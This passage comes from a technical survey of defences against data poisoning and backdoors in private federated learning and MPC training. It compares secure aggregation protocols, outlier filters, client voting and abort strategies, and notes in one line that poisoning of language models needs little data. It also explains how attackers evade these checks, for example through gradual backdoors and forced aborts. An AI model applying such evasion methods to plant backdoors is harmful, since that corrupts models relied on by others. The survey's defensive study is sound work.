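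*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) adds proofs of cosine similarity to an earlier secure aggregation protocol by Bell and colleagues. It also reports much faster norm proofs. In tests with a CIFAR-10 model, proving a limit on the largest entry took 0.02 seconds, compared with 79 seconds in ACORN. If such proofs become efficient enough, clients could prove both the size and direction of their updates in every round.

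*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) presents a design without permanent servers. In each round, a random committee of participants combines the updates under maliciously secure MPC. The committee must be large enough that a majority of its members are almost certainly honest. The design works with several existing methods, including FLTrust.

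To reduce the committee's work, participants do the first step themselves. If that step scales an update to length 1, for instance, every vector of length 1 is a possible result, so a participant only has to prove that its vector has length 1, without showing how it calculated the vector. With the RSA method (unrelated to the encryption system), combining updates of 100,000 parameters from 1,000 participants took about 46 seconds of processor time per round.

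### Grouping similar updates

Servers that have no trusted data can compare the updates with each other. FLAME, one of the three methods that did well in the comparison by Gehlhar and colleagues, uses the cosine similarity of every pair of updates to sort them into clusters, and keeps only the largest cluster. It then scales down any remaining update whose norm exceeds the median, and adds random noise to the average to weaken any backdoor that got through.

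In a bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov (2025) ran a version of FLAME with a simpler clustering method under maliciously secure MPC. Comparing the updates in pairs took most of the running time, while shrinking them and adding noise took little. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 clients and 499,500 among 1,000, and each comparison covers the full updates.

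A second version revealed some intermediate statistics to save time. The savings were noticeable but small compared with the time the comparisons took, and Yordanov concluded that they were not worth the loss of privacy.

Clustering treats the largest group of updates as honest. If honest clients hold very different data, their updates can spread over several clusters, and coordinated attackers might form the largest one without being a majority. Honest clients with unusual data also risk exclusion. An attacker whose updates stay close to the honest ones can remain in the main cluster, although the noise may weaken the attack.

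### Testing the data before training

In MPC training, clients submit their data once, so the servers can test it before training. The simplest test is a range check, such as checking that every age is between 0 and 120 and every label is a valid class. A distribution test compares a summary of the whole dataset, such as its average or the share of records in each category, with a reference or with the other parties' data. In both cases, the parties need to learn only whether the dataset passed.

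HOLMES (Chang, Sotiraki et al., 2023) runs distribution tests on hidden data by combining zero-knowledge proofs with MPC. A data owner can calculate many of the statistics on its own records and prove them correct, which takes less work than calculating them jointly on shares. The parties then use MPC where they have to combine hidden information from several owners.

A common test of this type is the chi-squared test. For each category, it squares the difference between the actual and expected number of records, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. Suppose a hospital submits 1,000 patient records, and the reference has equal numbers of patients in four age groups, so the expected number is 250 per group. If the hospital has 300, 250, 250 and 200, the total is 10 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 20. The limit for a 1% false-alarm rate is 11.3, so the dataset fails.

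The hospital may simply treat a larger share of young people than the reference population contains. With enough records, even a tiny difference fails the test. For example, with 100,000 records and shares of 25.5%, 25%, 25% and 24.5%, the result would again be 20. Parties with large datasets should therefore set the limit by how much difference they can tolerate, rather than by a fixed false-alarm rate.

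The same test easily misses a small amount of poisoned data. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records should have 500 in each of two classes, and an attacker moves ten from the first class to the second. The result is 0.4, far below the limit of 6.6. The attacker could move 40 records without exceeding the limit, or any number if it moved the same number in the other direction. Yet Jagielski and colleagues showed that a few mislabelled examples can be enough for an attack if a corrupt server amplifies them. Range checks also miss these changes, because every label is still valid.

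Dataset tests offer less protection in federated learning, where the server receives updates instead of data. A client could pass the test with a clean dataset and then compute its update from a different one. Preventing this would require the client to prove in zero knowledge that it did all of its local training on the tested data.

### Letting clients vote on the new model

The parties can also test the model after the server has combined the updates. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets clients vote on whether to accept the new model. The vote is designed to detect backdoors even if no voter has examples of the inputs the attacker targets. It relies on the assumption that planting a backdoor also changes the model's errors on ordinary inputs.

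1. The server sends the new model to ten random clients, along with about 20 recently accepted models.
2. Each client tests the models on its own data. For each class, it measures how often a model misclassifies examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. The client calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. It then checks whether the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones.
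4. If so, the client votes against the new model.
5. If enough clients vote against it, the server discards it and goes back to the previous model.

The server needs only the new model and the votes, so this method works with ordinary secure aggregation. Sending the old models adds about 200 megabytes per selected client, or about 20 with compression.

Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photos with 100 clients and on handwriting with 3,550 clients. The attacker tried to replace the model in a single round with one that classified cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds in the photo test, and one that misclassified an entire class in the handwriting test.

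The table shows the results when five votes were enough to reject a model. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| Old models compared | Photos: false alarms | Photos: missed attacks | Handwriting: false alarms | Handwriting: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

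The clients caught every attack when the history held 20 old models, but they missed many when it had a different length. The best setting may not suit another model. Each setting was also tested on at most 15 attacks, so the true miss rate could be almost 20% even where the clients missed none.

In another test, the attacker adjusted its update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The server and clients still caught every attack when they voted together. When the server tested the model without the clients, it missed a third of the attacks in two of the three data splits. The attacker did not know the clients' data, so it could not predict which errors they would notice.

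All of these attacks tried to replace the model in one round, which a well-chosen norm bound can stop by itself. The experiments did not test the backdoors that survive norm bounds, which build up gradually. Each step may change the error rates too little to stand out, and once clients accept a slightly poisoned model, it becomes part of the history they use to judge the next one.

The vote works poorly early in training, when error rates change sharply from round to round and clients may reject real improvements. In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues therefore started it only after about 500 rounds. Backdoors planted in earlier rounds disappeared quickly, and the clients caught all but one of the later attacks.

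Malicious clients can vote too, and may support a poisoned model or reject clean ones to hold up training. Andreina and colleagues estimate that a group of ten voters can include up to three malicious clients if half of the honest voters fail to notice an attack. But the seven honest clients would then cast only three or four votes against a poisoned model, fewer than the five required to reject it in the tests. If four votes were enough, the three malicious clients could block a clean model whenever one honest client mistakenly voted against it.

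### Comparing a client with its own past

Instead of comparing clients with each other, *FLDetector* (2022) compares each client's update with the one its history would suggest. Honest updates change in a fairly predictable way as the model changes, whereas crafted updates may not. The method predicts client i's update in round t as

$$\hat{u}_{i,t} = u_{i,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where u is the client's previous update, w is the model and H is an estimate of how updates change when the model changes. In a model with one parameter, suppose a client's last update was 1.0, the parameter has since fallen by 0.4, and H is 0.5. The predicted update is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. An actual update of 0.75 fits the prediction well, but an update of −2 is 2.8 away from it.

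The server averages each client's prediction errors over ten rounds. If the averages fall into distinct groups, it removes the clients in the group with the largest errors and restarts training.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method, although designed to cope with large numbers of malicious clients, often could not identify them accurately because honest clients' data differed too much. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in detection methods generally and adds that they often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers plant backdoors and others try to reduce overall accuracy.

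A client that mislabels its data once and then trains honestly on it may also go undetected, because its updates can be consistent from round to round. The method needs clients that take part regularly, since a phone that the server selects only once from a pool of millions has no earlier updates to compare.

### Which tests work with secure aggregation

Most of these tests need individual updates, although the servers do not always have to see them in the clear.

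| Test | Needs individual updates? | What the server or servers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other clients' data (SLVR) | Yes, as secret shares | The sum of the accepted updates |
| Similarity to a reference (FLTrust) | Yes, in the clear or as secret shares, unless clients prove their own weights | Under MPC, only the weighted average |
| Clustering (FLAME) | Yes, in the clear or as secret shares | Under full MPC, only the final average |
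| Distribution tests (HOLMES) | No, it tests the data | Whether the data passed |
| Voting (BaFFLe) | No | The new model and the votes |
| Client history (FLDetector) | Yes, over several rounds | Every client's updates |

FLDetector conflicts most directly with secure aggregation. Servers could in principle run it on shares, but they would have to store every client's past updates as shares and do much more computation. Voting is the easiest to add to an existing system with a single server, but it can only show that something is wrong with the model, not which client is responsible.

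### From a threshold to a decision to halt

The tests in this section are statistical, so honest contributions sometimes fail them, whereas cryptographic checks such as authentication tags almost never fail by accident. The parties have to choose a threshold, and even rare false alarms add up over a long training run.

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, and the rounds are independent. The chance of getting through 200 rounds without a false alarm is 0.99²⁰⁰, so the chance of at least one is

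$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

A protocol that halts at the first alarm would therefore stop most honest runs before they finished. The problem is worse if the servers test every update separately. With 100 clients and a 1% false-alarm rate per update, the chance of at least one false alarm in a single round is 63%.

To reduce the risk of a false alarm over 200 rounds to 5%, the false-alarm rate per round would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. But with a stricter threshold, the test also misses more attacks. Suppose the test produces a score that follows a bell curve in honest rounds, and an attack raises the average score by three standard deviations. The test then misses 25% of attacked rounds at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 68% at a rate of 0.026%.

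The parties can avoid some of this trade-off by halting only after alarms in two consecutive rounds. If each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row at some point in 200 rounds is about 2%. In the bell-curve example, the test has a 75% chance of detecting the attack in each attacked round, so a five-round attack would cause two consecutive alarms about 90% of the time.

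An attack that lasts a single round will almost never trigger this rule, but a norm bound can defend against it. Attackers who spread their work over many rounds may also avoid triggering the rule by raising the score by much less than three standard deviations.

Votes from several clients can also reduce false alarms. In the BaFFLe photo tests, a server judging the model alone raised false alarms in 11% to 19% of rounds, while ten clients with a quorum of five did so in 2% to 3%. Averaging a client's score over ten rounds, as FLDetector does, similarly reduces random variation by a factor of about three if the errors in different rounds are independent.

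Requiring repeated alarms or averaging doesn't help much if false alarms have a lasting cause. A hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's may fail the same test in every round, so waiting for a second alarm would only delay its exclusion. Several voters may also make the same mistake if they all have little data on the same class.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. At BaFFLe's false-alarm rate of 2.9% for photos, the server would discard about six good models in 200 rounds and lose only the work of those six rounds. At the same rate, a protocol that stopped permanently at the first alarm would have less than a 1% chance of completing all 200 rounds.

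## What the protocol does after an alarm

After an alarm, the parties can stop without a result, stop and name a cheater, or exclude the cheater and continue. In a long training run, they can also go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the rounds since then. The table shows what each option guarantees to honest parties.

| Response | Name of the guarantee | What honest parties get | How many parties may cheat |
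|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Security with abort | The correct result or none | All but one |
| Stop and name a cheater | Identifiable abort | The correct result, or none and the identity of at least one cheater | All but one |
| Exclude the cheater and continue | Guaranteed output delivery | The correct result | Fewer than half |
| Return to an earlier model | No standard name | A model from before the alarm | Depends on the earlier checks |

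The first three limits in the last column are the most that a protocol can promise in general, and many protocols tolerate fewer cheaters.

Naming a cheater is more useful if people outside the protocol can verify the accusation. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, by Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, extends SPDZ so that clients and outside observers can check the result and, if the protocol stops, see which server was responsible. The servers post their messages on a public bulletin board, along with commitments to their shares, so anyone can check an announced share against its commitment. This works even if all the servers are malicious. The evidence could support a fine or another contractual penalty.

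### Why a guaranteed result needs an honest majority

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that guaranteed output delivery is impossible in general if half or more of the parties may cheat. His proof concerns two parties who want to toss a coin by exchanging messages. Each party needs a fallback answer in case the other stops responding. Before the first message, the two fallback answers match half the time, and after the last message they always match. In a protocol with r rounds, at least one message must therefore raise the chance of a match by an amount on the order of 1/r. A cheater who stops at the right moment can use this jump to bias the other party's coin. Adding rounds makes the bias smaller but never negligible.

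The limit applies even to a simple sum. If two parties each pick 0 or 1 at random and add their numbers modulo 2, the result is a fair coin toss. A protocol that guaranteed this sum to both parties would contradict Cleve's theorem.

In secure aggregation, only the server needs the result, so the theorem doesn't apply directly if the server is honest. But protocols that rely on secret sharing run into a similar limit. Suppose n servers hold shares and any t of them can reconstruct the secret. If c servers cheat, the others can continue without them only if n − c is at least t. The data stays private only if c is less than t. Together, these conditions give

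$$c \le n - t \quad\text{and}\quad c \le t - 1, \quad\text{so}\quad 2c \le n - 1$$

The cheaters must therefore be a minority. Within that limit, a higher threshold protects privacy better but makes the protocol easier to stop. Rivinius and colleagues give the example of an election in which two thirds of the servers can reconstruct a secret. With nine servers, the threshold is six, so three malicious servers cannot stop the count and five that pool their shares cannot read the votes.

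### How one client can block training

Stopping at every failed check lets any malicious client block a round. If a fraction p of all clients is malicious and the server picks 500 at random, the chance that at least one of the 500 is malicious is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{500}$$

| Malicious share of all clients | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Attempts needed per completed round |
|---|---|---|
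| 0.01% | 5% | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 152 |

The last column assumes that every malicious client forces an abort whenever it can, and that the server draws a new group after each abort. If 1% of clients are malicious, training would almost stop. An ACORN-detect client with a 262,144-entry update needs 76 seconds of computation per attempt, so the clients filling each of the 500 places would together need more than three hours of computation for one completed round. In a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one malicious member can block training completely.

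Some of these aborts are avoidable because the server knows who sent an invalid proof and could in principle treat that client as a dropout. But the joint mask check cannot identify a client that commits to the wrong mask, so an attacker who wants to block training would choose this method.

Forcing aborts can also help attackers poison the model. If 1% of clients are malicious, a group of 500 contains five of them on average, and about 3% of groups contain ten or more. Attackers who work together could abort every round until they get such a group, giving them at least twice their usual influence in each completed round.

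If each abort exposes at least one malicious client and the server bans it, attackers can abort at most one round per malicious client. In an app with a million users, 0.1% of them malicious, that is no more than 1,000 rounds. This limit doesn't hold if attackers can easily create new accounts.

### The false abort in ACORN-detect

Honest clients could also stop the original version of ACORN-detect by accident. In its joint mask check, each client sends a random group element, receives a challenge from the server and replies. To avoid extra rounds, Bell and colleagues had the client send its group element with its masked update, and its reply with its next secure aggregation message.

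The server decided whose updates to include as soon as the masked updates arrived. Ma and colleagues noticed that an honest client could drop out after sending its update but before replying to the challenge. Its update was then still part of the sum. Its neighbours could help the server remove its masks, but only the client knew the random number needed for the reply. The check therefore failed, and the server stopped the round.

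This problem would have made the protocol fragile in practice. If each of 500 honest clients has a 0.1% chance of dropping out between the two messages, 39% of rounds fail without any attacker. If the chance is 1%, more than 99% of rounds fail, although secure aggregation can usually tolerate a much higher dropout rate.

Ma and colleagues repair the protocol by moving the challenge and the reply into a separate round, before the server decides whose updates to include. The server then includes only clients that have sent both a masked update and a reply. A client that drops out later no longer causes a failure, because the server already has its reply. The repair increases the number of rounds from six to seven. A malicious client can still force an abort by sending a false reply.

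### How ACORN-robust removes a cheater

To find clients that used the wrong mask, ACORN-robust compares what neighbours report. Neighbours are two clients that share a pairwise mask, so both should report the same one.

1. Each client creates random seeds for its pairwise masks and commits to them and to backup shares of them. It does this before it learns who its neighbours are.
2. Neighbours exchange seeds, and each pair adds its two seeds together to get the seed of their shared mask.
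3. The server checks that each client's backup shares match its committed seeds and disqualifies any client whose shares do not. The neighbours also check the shares they receive.
4. Clients send their masked updates with the usual proofs. Each pair of neighbours should also send identical commitments to their shared mask.
5. If the commitments differ, the server identifies the cheater and collects the masks it needs to remove that client's contribution. It repeats this step until the remaining clients' masks cancel.

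In the earlier example, B added 60 instead of the mask of 17 that it shares with C. C's commitment to 17 now exposes the difference. If C were also malicious, both could commit to the same false mask, and the comparison would not reveal it. Bell and colleagues therefore make clients commit to their seeds before learning who their neighbours will be.

The protocol guarantees an honest server a valid sum as long as the number of cheating clients stays below a set limit and not too many others drop out. Cheating clients and dropouts both count towards the losses the protocol can tolerate, so if it tolerates losing 10% of clients and up to 5% may cheat, only another 5% may drop out.

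The repeated search for cheaters adds rounds. Ma and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 clients, nine rounds are enough in at least 90% of runs if 1% of clients are malicious, 11 if 5% are and 13 if 10% are. Clients do little work during the search because they only send small messages they have already stored. The server does more work because it has to check the backup shares. With 1,000 clients and 40 neighbours each, this takes 1.6 million group operations, or about 40 seconds. The server cannot easily combine these checks, because it has to find out which clients cheated.

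### How Armadillo removes a cheater

In Armadillo, a committee of clients agrees on whom to exclude, so the protocol does not need repeated searches. Each client encrypts its update with its own key and splits the key into shares for the committee members.

1. Clients send their encrypted updates, key shares, commitments and proofs. The server removes every client with an invalid proof.
2. The server forwards the remaining clients' key shares to the committee. Each member decrypts its shares and compares them with the clients' commitments. If a share doesn't match, the member sends the server a complaint with evidence.
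3. The server checks the complaints and sends every member the same list of excluded clients. The members add up the shares of the remaining clients and return the totals, which the server uses to decrypt the sum of the updates.

The committee has to agree on one list because a cheater could send valid shares to some members and invalid ones to others. Suppose clients A, B and C have the keys 4, 7 and 2, and any two members can reconstruct a key from their shares. Each client hides its key as the value of a straight line at 0. Member 1 receives the line's value at 1, and member 2 receives its value at 2.

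| | Line | Share for member 1 | Share for member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + x | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 + 2x | 9 | 11 |
| C | 2 + 3x | 5 | 8 |
| Total of A, B and C | 13 + 6x | 19 | 25 |
| Total of A and B | 11 + 3x | 14 | 17 |

If C sends member 2 an invalid share and each member ignores the shares it cannot verify, member 1 returns 19 and member 2 returns 17. The line through these values gives 21 at 0, which is not the total for any group of clients. If both members leave out C, they return 14 and 17, and the server gets the correct total of 11.

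A malicious member cannot get an honest client excluded by inventing a complaint. If the client's encrypted share is valid, the member has to reveal the share's contents and prove that it decrypted them correctly. The server then compares the contents with the client's commitment. Checking a complaint takes at most about 0.14 milliseconds.

Malicious members can also return false totals. In the tested design, the committee has 512 members and the server needs 332 correct totals, which leaves 180 to spare. A missing total uses up one spare, while a false total uses up two because it isn't identified as false in advance. The server can handle 90 false totals if none are missing, or 60 false and 60 missing. In the protocol by Rivinius and colleagues, a false share uses up only one spare, because the commitments show that it is false.

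The same settings keep the clients' keys private if no more than 75 committee members collude with the server. If 5% of clients are malicious and 5% drop out, Ma and colleagues estimate a 2⁻⁵² chance that a randomly chosen committee fails to meet its requirements. If 10% are malicious, the committee needs 832 members, but the number of rounds stays the same.

Committee members use the same decryption keys for many rounds. An attacker who later takes over a member can therefore decrypt old shares that the server has kept. Members have to replace their keys from time to time and delete the old ones, unless the parties can rule out such attacks.

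| | ACORN-robust | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with 1,000 clients | 9 to 13 in most runs | 3 |
| Who takes part after the first round | All clients | The committee |
| Waiting time per round, with 10% dropouts allowed in total | 22.5 to 25.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| What the server can learn about an excluded client | Its whole update | Any invalid share a member complains about |

The waiting times differ because dropouts accumulate over the rounds. If a protocol can lose 10% of clients in total, Armadillo can lose about 3.3% in each of its three rounds. A protocol with 11 rounds can lose only 0.9% in each, so its server has to wait longer for slow clients in every round.

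The committee can also exclude a client to protect it if a malicious server has sent it a specially crafted model. Ma and colleagues suggest that clients send the committee a fingerprint of the model they received. Members then exclude any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's, so the server does not receive the sum that would reveal that client's data.

### What an abort can reveal

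An alarm can leak private data if it depends on that data. Suppose a corrupt server adds an error to a number that the servers later multiply by a secret bit. The multiplication removes the error if the bit is 0 but leaves the result wrong if the bit is 1. A protocol that checks only the final result would stop only when the bit is 1, so the attacker could learn the bit by seeing whether the protocol stopped.

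The tag check in SPDZ avoids this because its result depends on the error and the secret key, not on the data. Armadillo's complaints are also safe if the server is honest. Honest members never complain about honest clients, so a complaint reveals only a share that a cheater sent.

A cheater could submit an honest client's encrypted shares as its own. The members would find that the shares don't match the cheater's commitments, and their complaints would reveal the honest client's shares. Armadillo prevents this by tying each encrypted share to a particular round, sender and recipient. A copied share is then invalid under the cheater's name, and members can reject it without decrypting it.

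Statistical tests are harder to protect because their results have to depend on data. In BaFFLe, for example, a malicious server could send out a model that fails on only one class and infer from the votes against it which clients probably have examples of that class. Combining the votes under secure aggregation would hide who objected, but the total could still reveal something about the group.

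Repeating a round can reveal even more. In ACORN-detect, the server can still calculate the sum after the final check fails. Suppose the original version stopped because C dropped out after sending its update. The server can work out that A, B and C together contributed 13. If it repeats the round with only A and B, and they send the same updates, it gets 11 and can subtract to find that C's update was 2.

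Clients can make this subtraction less precise by training again on different examples before they repeat the round, but each new sum gives the server more information. Ma and colleagues cite So and others, who showed that a server can infer clients' data from the sums of many rounds if it doesn't choose the groups carefully.

### False accusations

A dishonest server could try to see an honest client's update by falsely claiming that the client cheated. Rajabi and Toorani (2026) explain in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* that the server may recover a client's pairwise masks or the client's own mask, but never both in the same round.

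Suppose A hides its number, 4, by adding two pairwise masks, 31 and 45, and its own mask, 22. The sum is 102, which wraps to 2, so A sends 2. If the server knows only the 22, the pairwise masks still hide A's number. If it knows all three masks, it can subtract their total, 98, from 2 to get −96, which wraps to 4.

In ACORN-robust, the server breaks the rule for clients that appear to have cheated, collecting both kinds of mask so that it can remove their contributions. An honest server does this only to clients that really cheated, but a malicious server could falsely accuse any client. This is one reason Bell and colleagues prove privacy only for a semi-honest server.

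Ma and colleagues suggest that the server should have to send proof of the misbehaviour before other clients release the masks, though this would require more communication. Armadillo avoids this attack because the server never recovers an individual client's mask, but a malicious server can still misuse its complaints, as described earlier.

The malicious-server versions of Rajabi and Toorani's protocol use signed messages to confirm which clients took part. This makes it harder for a server to tell some clients that a participant stayed and others that it dropped out. But these versions don't cover malicious clients, so they don't solve the problem of removing a cheater without trusting the server.

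### Banning anonymous clients

Excluding a client from one round doesn't stop it from returning in the next. A server that knows its clients' identities can ban the cheater. If clients are anonymous and use a new pseudonym in every round, the server cannot recognise a client it has banned.

Lu, Cui and Lu, in *WhiteCloak* (2026), add bans to ACORN without revealing who the clients are. A separate organisation, the issuer, first registers each client under a unique ID, which keeps attackers from creating many false identities. In each round, the client derives a new pseudonym from this ID and proves in zero knowledge that:

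- the issuer registered its ID
- its new pseudonym comes from that ID
- the ID is not on the list of banned clients.

In WhiteCloak, the server can add a misbehaving pseudonym to a blocklist without knowing the ID behind it. If the client returns under a new pseudonym, it cannot prove that its ID is not on the list. WhiteCloak also removes the client's current update and mask from the sum, even if the client submitted them under different pseudonyms.

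The server can keep several lists of offenders and move a client up one list with each new offence. It bans only clients on the highest list from later rounds. Bans can expire automatically, and a client can appeal by proving its innocence.

This tolerance matters if the server also acts on statistical tests. At the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, banning each client after one alarm would remove most honest clients within 200 rounds, while banning after five alarms would remove only about 5% of them. But an attacker could also cheat five times before being banned. This does little harm if the server removes each bad update, but it could cause five aborts in a protocol that stops at every alarm.

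With 500 clients, 25 of them on the highest list, WhiteCloak increased a client's time per round from 6.6 to 8.0 seconds for a small image model. These figures are weak evidence about very large systems, because the list could grow to 1,000 entries if 0.1% of a million clients were malicious.

The amount of extra data WhiteCloak needs is less clear. The abstract gives 35.68 kilobytes, but the text gives 0.03 kilobytes. The larger figure is more plausible, because the comparison table appears to list megabytes as kilobytes. It gives 5.67 kilobytes for ACORN, but Bell and colleagues reported 5.67 megabytes over 160 rounds, or about 35 kilobytes per round. If WhiteCloak needs another 36 kilobytes in each round, it would roughly double the data for this small model but add little for a large one.

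Lu and colleagues also say that ACORN can detect a wrong mask but cannot identify the client that used it. This is true of ACORN-detect, but in their table they apply it to ACORN-robust, which Bell and colleagues designed to identify such clients.

WhiteCloak assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious server could put honest clients on the list, with lasting consequences. Lu and colleagues propose that the issuer, the server and the clients together maintain a shared record of all checks, so that clients can verify why the server banned them. They consider the full design of this record outside the paper's main scope.

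### Restarting without the cheater

In MPC training, the servers can respond to identifiable abort by removing the cheater and starting again. They will eventually get a result if enough honest servers remain. If the protocol does not identify the cheater, restarting with the same servers achieves little because the cheater can stop the next run too.

Restarting can take a long time. With ten servers, four of them malicious, the protocol may need five runs if each failed run exposes only one cheater. Rivinius and colleagues point out that SPDZ-style protocols also need new prepared numbers for each group of servers. Preparing for every possible group in advance would require about 1,000 sets for ten servers. Preparation takes most of the time in SPDZ, so it would be slow to prepare either after each restart or for every group in advance.

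The servers may also have to ask clients for their data again. In SPDZ, the servers need every share to reconstruct the data or a partly trained model, so they cannot recover either if an excluded server withholds its share. With threshold secret sharing, the remaining servers can continue from the shares they already hold. Rivinius and colleagues avoid restarts this way, as long as the number of cheaters stays within the limit.

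A restart can be unfair even if its result is correct. In an auction, a cheater could see how others bid in the failed run, then change its own bid. In training, an attacker could examine the model from a failed run to see whether its poisoned data had worked, then submit more effective poisoned data in the next run. The parties could prevent this by keeping the clients' commitments from the first run and requiring the clients to use the same data again.

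Some existing protocols add another layer of secret sharing so that a cheater learns nothing from a failed run. Rivinius and colleagues note that this makes restarts safer but not faster.

Ma and colleagues also require a new identification number for every attempt at a round and a fixed ID for every client. If an Armadillo server restarted a round with the same number and gave a client's place to someone else, the new client could submit the old client's encrypted shares. The shares would look valid, and the resulting complaints could reveal them.

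### Returning to an earlier model

The parties can save time by restarting from a saved model instead of from the beginning. This is easy in federated learning, because the server sees the model after every round and can keep copies. It should also save anything else that affects later rounds, such as the optimiser's running averages, the current norm bound and the clients' past test scores. Otherwise, repeated rounds may behave differently from the original ones.

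In MPC training, the servers can save shares of the model as they go, but they can trust the saved shares only if they have checked the computation that produced them. The three-server protocol by Dalskov and colleagues allows such checks during training because it keeps the tag key secret. If the servers check every five hours and a later check fails, they lose at most five hours of work. If they check only at the end and that check fails, they have no verified model to return to.

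A passed tag check shows only that the servers trained the model correctly, so the clients' data may still have been poisoned. In federated learning, the saved model can also be poisoned if an attack starts long before the alarm. In the earlier example, 25 malicious clients out of 500 could move the model by 5 in 100 rounds if honest clients didn't oppose them. If the alarm came only after those 100 rounds, going back ten rounds would remove 0.5 of that shift and leave 4.5 in the saved model.

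The server would have to return to a model from before the attack started, but may not know when that was. With secure aggregation, it cannot look for the attacker's earlier updates or subtract them from the model, because it never saw them individually. Identifying the responsible clients after training requires other records.

Going back further also takes longer. At the speeds that Ma and colleagues simulated for 1,000 clients, repeating 500 rounds would take about five to eight hours with Armadillo and at least 28 to 47 hours with ACORN-robust, not counting local training.

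Continued training sometimes removes the poison without a rollback. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, it removed the backdoor for ordinary 7s but not the one for European-style 7s, so it is unreliable against the attacks that norm bounds are most likely to miss.

A rollback also has little lasting effect if the attackers can take part again. Before it repeats the rounds, the server needs to exclude them or change its rules, for example by tightening the norm bound. Even a complete restart reproduces the problem if the poison is in a dataset that passes every check, because the parties train on the same records again.

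## Why some poison cannot be told from honest data

Some poisoned contributions pass every check, however carefully the parties choose the rule and the threshold. An attacker can pose as an honest client with unusual data. Theorems show that attackers can influence the model to some extent under any training method, and that finding certain backdoors would require breaking standard cryptography. In experiments with language models, the amount of poison an attacker needed hardly grew with the size of the dataset, so in a large dataset it can be too small a share to stand out. These results rest on different assumptions, and private training meets only some of them.

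### An attacker or an unusual client?

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter, x. The model fits the data of nine hospitals best at x = 0, and the data of the tenth, a children's hospital, best at x = 10. Each hospital's loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data, is half the squared distance between x and that hospital's best value.

If all ten hospitals are honest, the best value for the group is the average, 1. If the tenth is an attacker with invented data, the best value for the honest hospitals is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. An answer of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in both cases, and any other answer is further off in one of them.

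Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a general limit. Let δ be the share of clients that may be malicious. Let ζ² be an upper limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ, measured as their average squared distance from the mean gradient. For any training method, there are clients for which the final model x satisfies

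$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Here f is the average loss of the honest clients. Its gradient ∇f is zero at the best model, so the left side measures how far training ended from the best model. In the hospital example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 10, so the limit is 0.25, the square of the unavoidable error of 0.5. The excess loss has a similar limit, proportional to δζ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

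The limit doubles if either the share of attackers or the variation between honest clients doubles. It disappears if there are no attackers or if all honest clients have the same data. Longer training does not reduce it. Karimireddy and colleagues also describe methods whose error is of the same order, so nobody can improve the limit by more than a constant factor.

This problem would remain without secure aggregation, because the proof holds even when the server sees every client's complete loss function, which reveals more than unmasked updates would. But the proof doesn't cover a server with other sources of information. An auditor who could visit the children's hospital and inspect its records might establish that its patients exist, but private training rules out that kind of inspection.

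### How outlier filters harm minority clients

Suppose the hospitals' model has a second parameter that matters only for children. Nine hospitals have no reason to change it, so their updates to it are 0. The children's hospital pushes it towards 10. If the server averages the updates, the parameter moves a tenth of the remaining distance in each round and reaches 8.8 after 20 rounds. If the server takes the median instead, the update is 0 in every round, so the model never learns anything about children.

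When only one participant changes a parameter, that participant may be honest and have unusual data, or may be an attacker planting a backdoor in a parameter that nobody else uses. Averaging lets the change in either way, and the median keeps it out either way. Like the median, a tight norm bound suppresses honest changes along with malicious ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this harm with handwritten digits. In one experiment, 20 honest clients held different digits, and each digit was rarer than the one before. In another, five of 25 clients were malicious and copied an honest client's updates. The experiments compared plain averaging with four robust methods:

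- Krum selects the single update that is closest to its neighbours.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.
- Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a starting guess, and then averages.

They also tried each method with bucketing, in which the server first averages the updates of randomly chosen pairs of clients. These averages differ less than the individual updates, so a method that looks for outliers is less likely to ignore a minority. The table shows the accuracy of the final model.

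| Method | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Five copying clients | Five copying clients, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

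These models had learned only the two or three most common digits, despite their accuracy of 80% to 90%. The filters caused this even without an attacker. When all clients had similar data, every method reached at least 97.7% accuracy without attackers and at least 90% with them.

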